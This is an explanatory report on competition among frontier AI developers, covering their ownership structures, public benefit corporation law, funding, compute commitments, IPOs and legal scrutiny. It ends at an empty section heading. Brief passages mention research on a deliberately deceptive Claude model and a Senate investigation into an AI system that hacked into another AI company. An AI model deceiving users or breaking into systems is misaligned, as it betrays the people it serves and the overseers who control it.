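# Competition among frontier AI developers and the scrutiny of how they are governed and funded

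## Who the developers are, and how such a company is owned and controlled

A frontier developer is a company that builds artificial-intelligence models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Five American companies dominate the field: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket maker that absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. They compete for customers, researchers and computing capacity, at a cost that only very large investors, suppliers and the stock market can meet. Yet *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all declare a mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic have also built unusual legal structures around their missions. Regulators, courts and the public now ask whether such structures can keep a company to its mission while it competes with its rivals and depends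 on its funders.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints those directors. OpenAI's shares do not trade on any exchange. It confidentially filed paperwork for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and may list in 2027. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

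Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a PBC. A group of trustees with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its board. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, call it the first frontier AI lab to go public, which is true only if SpaceX is not counted as a frontier AI lab.

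Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, and investors can't buy shares in it separately. Lévesque classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. Meta is another listed for-profit. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60% of the votes, according to the brokerage Webull. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X along with its rockets and satellites. It raised $75 billion when it went public in June, as Ruwitch reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), and Musk kept control.

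### Owning, electing and managing

A share usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote. Shareholders use the vote mainly to elect a board of directors, which manages the company or, more often, hires and supervises the executives who do. The law textbook Open Casebook explicitly corrects the common assumption that a company's owners run it.

State law sets the rules for how a company is controlled, and OpenAI and Anthropic fall under Delaware's. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and holders of a majority of the votes can in most cases remove a director with or without cause. The statute also lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect its own directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

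Shareholders who hold a majority of a company's stock can replace its board, but they cannot make the board's decisions, as a Delaware case of July 2026 shows. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash, and two investment funds that had already lent it money offered a rescue that would leave them with most of its stock. On the plaintiffs' account, which the court took as true at that stage, holders of more than half the existing shares objected and asked for a vote. The board committee in charge of the deal approved it without one. Judge Cook dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit (*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook, 2026).

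Directors owe legal duties called fiduciary duties. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. It also forbids breaking the law to make a profit. The duty of care requires directors to learn the material facts before deciding. Courts enforce this duty loosely. A director generally breaches it only through gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can excuse the director from paying damages. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision that an unconflicted board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Courts therefore scrutinize a director who profits from a deal much more closely than one who only misjudged a product's risk. For decisions about product risk,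 the power to replace directors often matters more than the wording of their duties.

That power need not be proportional to ownership. An invented company, Quarry AI, has 100 shares worth $1 million each. Outside investors hold 95 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 5 Class B shares with 20 votes each. She owns 5% of Quarry, a stake worth $5 million, and would get 5% of any dividend. But she casts 100 of the 195 votes, or 51.3%, so she can choose every director, and the directors can make her chief executive. The outside investors cannot remove her or the directors, even though they put up nearly all the money.

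Someone who owns a fraction *f* of the shares has a majority of the votes if each of those shares carries *k* votes, every other share carries one, and *k* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*. A 5% owner needs more than 19 votes a share. At ten votes a share, the founder would need a little over 9% of the company.

Suppose Quarry needs cash and sells 20 new Class A shares. The founder may not mind that her stake falls to 4.2%, but she now has only 100 of 215 votes, or 46.5%, and has lost her majority. Anyone who wants to keep control of a company that must keep raising money faces this basic problem. Quarry could instead sell shares with no votes. Its charter could fix the founder's votes at, say, 51% however many shares the company issues. Or it could create a special share whose holder elects three of the five directors, even if that share carries no claim on profits. The holder could be a founder,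 a group of trustees or a charity. Anthropic and OpenAI both use special stock of this general kind.

SpaceX combines two of these methods. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class B shares carry ten votes each and also elect a majority of the board, and the company expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. That makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, exempt from some of the exchange's governance requirements. Extra votes for insiders are common in founder-led technology companies, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, and they leave public shareholders few ways to challenge management.

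Control of a company has legal limits. If Quarry, a Delaware company, bought a data center from its founder, other shareholders could challenge the price in court. The directors and the founder would be protected if a committee of disinterested directors had approved the deal, if a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders had favored it, or if it was fair.

### Four ways of organizing the company

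Two facts about a company settle most of what follows: whom its directors must serve, and who can replace them.

| Form | Whom the directors must serve | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company and its stockholders | Holders of a majority of the votes, usually many separate investors |
| Founder-controlled company | The company and its stockholders, exactly as above | The founder |
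| Public benefit corporation | A balance of stockholders' returns, the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose | Stockholders, unless the charter gives the power to a special class |
| Nonprofit-controlled company | In the for-profit company, whomever its own legal form requires; in the nonprofit, the charitable purpose | The nonprofit's board replaces the for-profit's directors |

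A company can have more than one of these forms, because some concern its duties and others concern who holds the votes. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a nonprofit. Alphabet has the duties of an ordinary corporation, but its founders hold shares with extra votes.

The board of an ordinary Delaware company must serve the stockholders' interest and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. It can spend heavily on safety because an accident would ruin the business, or because customers pay for reliability, but it may not knowingly give up long-run value purely for the public's sake. Founder control does not change these legal duties, but it does mean that investors cannot dismiss a founder who spends on something unprofitable or cuts something worthwhile.

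Directors of a PBC have a different duty. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance the stockholders' financial return, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct significantly affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. When the board of an ordinary company sells control of it, the directors must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that directors of a PBC need not pursue price alone, so they could in principle turn down the highest bidder for the sake of the company's purpose.

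Directors could also take the highest bid. The statute deems directors to have met their duties on a balancing decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook compared that last condition to the test for corporate waste, under which the company must have received nothing for what it gave. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom a PBC is supposed to benefit, and only some stockholders may sue over how directors balance these interests. The company must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but it need not publish one unless its charter or bylaws require it. Investors with enough votes can still replace a board that favors the public over returns, because the ordinary rules on electing and removing directors apply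 to PBCs.

Control by a nonprofit is one way to close that gap. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. If the charity holds the stock that elects the for-profit's board, investors can own most of the business without being able to take it over. Control then depends on who chooses the charity's directors. Delaware law gives a nonprofit's members the role of stockholders by default, but its charter can change this. Many charities have no members apart from the directors, who pick their own successors. This keeps investors out, but it also means that nobody outside the board can vote the directors out if they neglect the charity's purpose.

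### Where the money comes from

Investors who buy shares (equity) have no right to be repaid by the company. They get part of whatever the company becomes worth and usually some votes, so each sale of shares can shift control.

Lenders are repaid with interest and get no votes, but they attach conditions to their loans, and a borrower that breaches one may have to negotiate from a weak position. MPower's lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was about to miss that deadline when the two funds presented their final terms.

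Those terms relied on convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares at a set price. The funds could swap nearly $109 million of what MPower owed them for stock at $2.04 a share, a price the final agreement raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. A separate agreement let them appoint seven directors and veto new stock, new debt, and the hiring or firing of managers. AI developers in much stronger positions have also borrowed through convertible notes, and their lenders may become shareholders in the same way.

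Convertible notes can also make a company's accounts misleading. Suppose an investor lends Quarry $10 million, convertible at $1 million a share, and the share price then triples. The ten shares Quarry may have to hand over are now worth $30 million, and if it carries the note at market value, it must record a loss of about $20 million even though it has paid out no cash. Revaluations of this kind caused most of the $80.7 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. Its operating loss, which leaves them out, was $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company's whole bill for compute and infrastructure in those months was just under $9 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) cannot be right to blame the $80.7 billion loss on the cost of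 computing power.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity, often years ahead and before the company has the revenue to pay for it. Like a loan, it obliges the company to make payments, but it brings in no cash. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, about $45 billion in all, for capacity at a data center in Tennessee, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. The two companies sell competing models. Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers total roughly $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). More than $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, and about half is due after 2030.

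### Going public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The company can begin by submitting a confidential draft for SEC staff to read. Anthropic submitted its draft around the start of June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, which allowed Anthropic to sell the shares. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share that evening.

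By the time the offering closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about 23.6 million of those shares and kept the proceeds, roughly $2 billion. The company also sold $26 billion of stock outside the public offering in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors, who included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

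The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which investors are meant to use to decide whether to buy shares. It must set out the business's risks, how the company will use the money it raises, executive pay, dealings with insiders, the rights attached to each class of stock, and audited accounts. The SEC reviews the filing for disclosure and does not judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the company governs itself wisely.

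Investors can learn a good deal from a company's disclosures. Before buying, SpaceX's investors could see that the company had already promised more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds elsewhere, largely to repay debt and buy radio spectrum. Fortune (2026) calculated that this left less than $18 billion for building AI capacity. Anthropic's investors could read that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. OpenAI has published no prospectus. The $50 billion figure for its annualized revenue at the end of November, nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter, comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

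## How the competition has intensified

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. GPT-4 then topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, for roughly a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. No model since GPT-4 has led for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median model had kept it for about seven weeks, the news site The Decoder reported from the same data.

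Rivalry explains only part of this. The seven-week figure is for models, so it also falls when a company beats its own model. Progress has sped up too. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, which Epoch AI connects with the rise of reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Leads are also smaller than when GPT-4 came out far ahead of every other model, and most leaders since then have only narrowly beaten the one before.

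### A year of overtaking

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes another widely watched ranking, the Intelligence Index. In February 2026 Google led it by four points with a model that cost less than half as much to run as its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By mid-June Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time, and also had the highest-ranked available model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

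In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth. Its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had been due in June but was still unreleased, and Fortune (2026) reported that many industry insiders doubted Google could catch up. After a new Meta model outranked all of Google's, Meta's head of AI wrote "gemini who?" on X. Eleven weeks later, Google was third with Gemini 4 Neon, which was released on November 18 and scored 61, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

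Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one that Google had launched on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The number of releases is a poor measure of strength, since Google had also released four of its cheaper Flash models in the 106 days before Google fell to tenth. Artificial Analysis described Neon as a small improvement over its predecessor, at about 17% lower cost per task.

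Rankings have their own weakness because there are many of them, and a model can place differently on each. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that one model ranked third on the Intelligence Index, second on another general index and first on a coding index. Artificial Analysis also revises its mix of tests, so comparing a model's rank in two different months is safer than comparing its scores.

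### What a task costs

Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. A lower token price does not always mean a lower bill, because one model may need far more tokens than another to finish the same job. Artificial Analysis therefore calculates a cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its index on a model by the number of tasks in the index. Neon costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, compared with promotional rates of $2 and $10 for its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon, but Neon is cheaper per task because it uses fewer tokens.

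The cheaper models from different companies cost about the same per task. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) put that model at $0.58 a task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.53. The Gemini figure relied on a discount that expires at the end of the year. All such comparisons are limited because they record what a developer charges, and a developer with enough capital can charge less than it spends.

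Chinese developers put downward pressure on prices. Many publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any hosting company can therefore sell access to the same model, so none can charge much above cost. In the summer of 2026, V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thought it might be the best value on the market. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its discounted price, cost about 14 times as much per token written.

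The cheap models are also close behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. That gap matters a great deal to a customer who needs the strongest coding agent available, but it hardly matters for a task like sorting invoices.

OpenAI has cut its prices, and accounts differ on why. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026) cites cheaper Chinese models. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* describes an attempt to win business customers from Anthropic. Both could be right, since the two pressures affect different products. In October OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, aimed at high-volume tasks such as data entry, at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

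Price competition has so far done little visible damage to the leading developers. Anthropic told investors that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 85% in the third quarter (Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*). Its margin would be lower if it had been forced to match DeepSeek's prices.

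### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reported that the amended prospectus gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $1.382 billion for the third quarter. The difference, $1.163 billion, matches the figure for the first half of 2025.

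OpenAI started well ahead, with revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jin and Driebusch's *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*. Anthropic's figures below come from its filings, and OpenAI's come from documents it gave investors, which reporters later saw.

| 2026 | Anthropic: revenue | Anthropic: operating result | OpenAI: revenue | OpenAI: operating result |
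|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) |

OpenAI's third-quarter loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. With the same costs left out, its second-quarter loss was $10.1 billion, not $12.3 billion, so its losses grew slightly in the third quarter. Press reports have compared this adjusted loss with Anthropic's unadjusted loss of $567 million, which makes OpenAI's results look better relative to Anthropic's than they were. Anthropic's own adjusted result for the quarter was a profit.

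Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in that quarter. Its revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, after increases of 132% and 144%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. OpenAI grew by roughly 50% in the same three months, a similar rate, but fell further behind in dollars.

Anthropic's lead may also be smaller than the table suggests. In September several outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at nearly $70 billion, but documents OpenAI had shared with investors put it at almost $50 billion. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* traces most of the discrepancy to an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, which counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon Web Services. OpenAI does not count these sales. The $70 billion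 was a rough estimate, but if the same difference affects the quarterly accounts, it would amount to about $5 billion a quarter and close most of the $7 billion gap between the two companies.

Then OpenAI's growth stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Hindustan Times attributes this largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2, after a surge in sales that followed GPT-6 in September. Even at that rate, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than it did between July and September.

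Anthropic's slow third quarter has a similar explanation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, blames a run of models that users disliked while OpenAI's were improving, and he expects a rebound after the better-liked Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, much of each company's revenue depends on how much customers like its latest model, and a lead in sales can be lost almost as easily as a lead in the rankings.

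The customer figures are some evidence against this. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much rather than leaving. But the figure covers a year in which almost everyone was buying more AI, and a customer can multiply its spending with Anthropic while also trying OpenAI's models. OpenAI has by far the larger consumer audience, with about 100 million people paying for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

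Some of the revenue may come from competitors. Other developers pay to use a strong model and then train their own on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, and the prospectus does not show how much revenue depends on it.

### Why the race costs so much

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even on the adjusted figures. The largest cost at both OpenAI and Anthropic is computing, which is used to train new models and to answer users. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the split. It spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, or about 59 cents per dollar of revenue, while its gross margin implies that serving customers cost only about 15 cents. On the usual definitions, most of the rest would be training and research. Developers cannot easily skip that spending because the median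 leader stays ahead for seven weeks.

Serving users is a heavier financial burden for OpenAI because more than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and answering their questions still takes computing power. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, up from 33%.

Frontier developers also spend heavily on staff and sales. OpenAI's stock-based pay alone exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier and about 40% of revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). Few researchers can improve a frontier model, and the companies competing for them pay largely in shares that have risen sharply in value. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026.

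Developers also have to order computing capacity long before they know how much customers will want. In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved and secured $5 billion of it through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear contracts. The company named this as a main cause of its return to an operating loss (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026)). Developers that reserve too little must pay a premium or turn customers away, but most of these contracts cannot be canceled, so reserving too much means paying for idle machines. With revenue growing several-fold a year, reserving too little has looked like the worse mistake.

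Anthropic has accumulated roughly $900 billion in spending commitments, which run as far as 2045. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of 2030. That averages nearly $190 billion a year over four years, while its annualized revenue is $50 billion. Anthropic owes less over the same period and earns more, so OpenAI depends much more heavily on growth, which stopped this autumn, at least for a while.

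### The order of the listings

SpaceX was the first to go public, in June 2026. Its shares reached $202, then fell to $153 within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). Its two rivals had also begun the process by then, with Anthropic announcing its confidential draft registration on June 1 and OpenAI filing one on June 8. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that three American companies might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had done on a US exchange. Google had meanwhile announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI construction.

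OpenAI had aimed to list in the second half of 2026, but by late June it was leaning toward 2027. Its advisers worried about choppy markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion. In September Altman cited safety concerns, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026)). Those concerns had some basis, since OpenAI had just withdrawn a planned model that failed its own standards, but market conditions and valuation had already made a delay likely in June.

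Anthropic went ahead in November. Before that, OpenAI had tried to close a private funding round of around $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). OpenAI raised less, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

As of early December, OpenAI has only its confidential draft and no listing date. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would be ready in 2027 and could list that year. The flat autumn makes a listing harder, because OpenAI's first public prospectus will be compared with Anthropic's.

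### Open at the top, closed to newcomers

The argument that the field is becoming more contestable rests on how quickly companies have lost their leads. Google went from first to tenth to third within a year. Meta, which was barely competitive for a time, passed Google in September, and in the same month SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored the same as Google's best model at a medium setting. Anthropic overtook a company that had nearly three times its revenue in 2025, without burning much cash. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion. Customers have benefited, since they can buy what was recently the best performance for a fraction of its former price.

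Yet the same few companies are doing the overtaking. Google and Meta could afford a bad year because search and advertising paid for it. Anthropic spent little of its cash, but having it still helped, because a supplier is unlikely to sign a ten-year contract with a customer that may not last three years. Newcomers mostly compete with less capable models. Thinking Machines, a young American company, released an efficient small model in November that scored 20 on the index where Neon scored 61. The strongest outside challenge comes from the Chinese open-weight developers, who hold down the price of everything except the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to earn the money for their commitments from those newest models.

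The evidence is consistent with fierce competition among perhaps five American companies at the top, where it is hard for anyone else to enter. The number may shrink further. OpenAI held more than $130 billion at the end of September and is in no immediate danger, but with its current losses and commitments it must keep raising money, and investors gave it less this autumn than it asked for.

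## The case for funding the race with investors' money

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that they need investors' money to influence how AI develops. On their account, a company that wants AI to benefit humanity has to work at the frontier, and staying there costs far more than donors will give. Investors can supply the money, but they want ordinary shares in return. A company can sell them those shares and keep its public purpose if it writes the purpose into its charter and gives someone other than the investors the power to protect it.

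Other defenders of the industry focus less on these structures than on their critics. They think lawsuits, investigations and new rules mostly help competitors, and that the resulting delay helps China. The two defenses are hard to reconcile, because several of the developers are asking for binding rules.

### From a mission to a share sale

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its reasoning in May 2025, when its lawyers replied to a petition from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The group had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the company's charitable assets. The *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relies on the charter's statement that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to deal effectively with the effects of artificial general intelligence on society. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that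 do most economically valuable work better than people.

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, reached the same conclusion about the frontier. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* gives an example from 2023 of research that requires a capable model. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning to build a version of Claude that deceived its users, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* adds that the company's strategy assumes powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier, and that competition over safety will push rivals to improve in a "race to the top". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, Anthropic's draft prospectus similarly argued that AI poses threats only AI can confront,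 so making it safer means making it more powerful.

OpenAI's founders first expected donations to pay for their research. But GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and OpenAI told Bonta that donations could never have covered such growth. Among its rivals in 2025, Google had committed $75 billion to AI and Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyers argued that it had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

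Anthropic's fundraising grew just as quickly. Its first large round, in 2021, brought in $124 million, which a very rich donor could have donated. By May 2026 it was raising $65 billion in a single round, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, far more than its revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

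OpenAI's case for ordinary shares rests on its experience with capped returns. From 2019 it offered investors a capped return, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. It warned them that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. Microsoft invested billions on these terms. By 2025, however, OpenAI was telling Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them conventional equity. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure in the near future.

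Finally, the developers argue that this change need not give investors control of the company. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the directors of the new PBC, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. It pointed to Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The draft prospectus called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that their decisions might lower the value of the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

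The public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds some protection because a PBC's directors may refuse the highest bid. Twitter's directors did not have that freedom when Musk made his very high offer for the site, the law professor Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

### Where the developers' argument is strong and where it is weak

Investors have accepted the last two steps. The public bought Anthropic's stock even though the founders can outvote every other shareholder on most questions, and Google and Amazon hold non-voting Anthropic shares. Investors balked at OpenAI's cap on their returns, but they have been quite willing to give up control. So a developer can probably raise enormous sums while withholding votes from its funders.

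It is harder to know whether the people with the votes will use them for the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) noted that Anthropic tells investors it cannot assure them it will achieve its purpose. If the people with the votes gave up a company's purpose the first time it cost serious money, that would be strong evidence against this part of the case.

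OpenAI's heavy losses support the argument from capital more clearly than Anthropic's accounts do. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still held all but $9.4 billion of the money it had raised. The $9.4 billion it had used is a huge sum for a charity, but far less than the amounts usually quoted to show that donations could never be enough. The best defence of the argument is that unspent cash reassures suppliers, who would hardly have accepted Anthropic's commitments from a company that depended on annual gifts. The argument would be refuted if a developer stayed at the frontier on donations or capped returns, but none has done so yet.

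The argument's weakest step is the claim that influence requires being at the frontier, and the other steps depend on it. Each developer gives the others as its reason for racing. OpenAI cited Google, Meta and Musk's xAI. Musk had been an early member of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked there. A company that joins the race to make it safer also makes it faster, and the argument contains no point at which the company should stop. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That may still be more than any university can afford, but most of the computing power went to other research.

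Staying at the frontier can also prevent a company from using the influence it gained there. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

The developers' best answer to critics of this funding is that rivals copy one another. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and offered outside evaluators desks and badges in the company's offices. Within a day, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). A research institute with no frontier model would have struggled to get that promise from OpenAI.

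But California's legislature influenced AI developers without competing with them. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires transparency from developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic can claim a little of the credit, since it was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. If laws and public pressure change rivals' behavior as much as a safety-minded competitor does, the main reason for joining the race no longer holds.

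### When the challenger is a competitor

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many of its most powerful critics, Musk above all, would profit if it failed. Musk was by then building xAI, and in February 2025 he had bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, which the lawyers called a sham meant to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising. His lawsuit sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman. At trial, the lawyers said Musk had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided that he controlled it. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Even a losing lawsuit like this can benefit a competitor, because it takes up a rival's time and unsettles the rival's investors for two years.

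Musk's motives don't determine whether his complaint was right, though, and people with no AI company of their own had made similar complaints. The petitioners were nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, and a group of former OpenAI employees had asked to file a brief supporting Musk's suit.

OpenAI's letter also contains good evidence that scrutiny can help. The petitioners wrote on April 9 that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. OpenAI's lawyers called this a misconception, but the board did not decide to keep that control until May, after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The protection OpenAI now offers as proof of its good faith came at least partly from the process its defenders complain about. Bonta's office also separated a rival's interest from the public's by refusing to let Musk sue on the state's behalf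 while continuing its own review.

The scrutiny did overlap. Two attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's plan while a federal court considered Musk's claims about the charity's assets, and Bonta's office said that questions about the charity's tax status belonged to the Internal Revenue Service. Such duplication is expensive for a company whose investors have set conditions on their money. Yet OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, ten months after announcing the plan, while Musk's suit was still pending. Some inquiries also cover separate matters. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley is investigating OpenAI over an AI system that hacked into another AI company.

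If this scrutiny caused a financing to collapse or a developer to abandon a safety program, that would show it does real damage. A ruling on the merits for a complainant with no commercial interest would be strong evidence to the contrary.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

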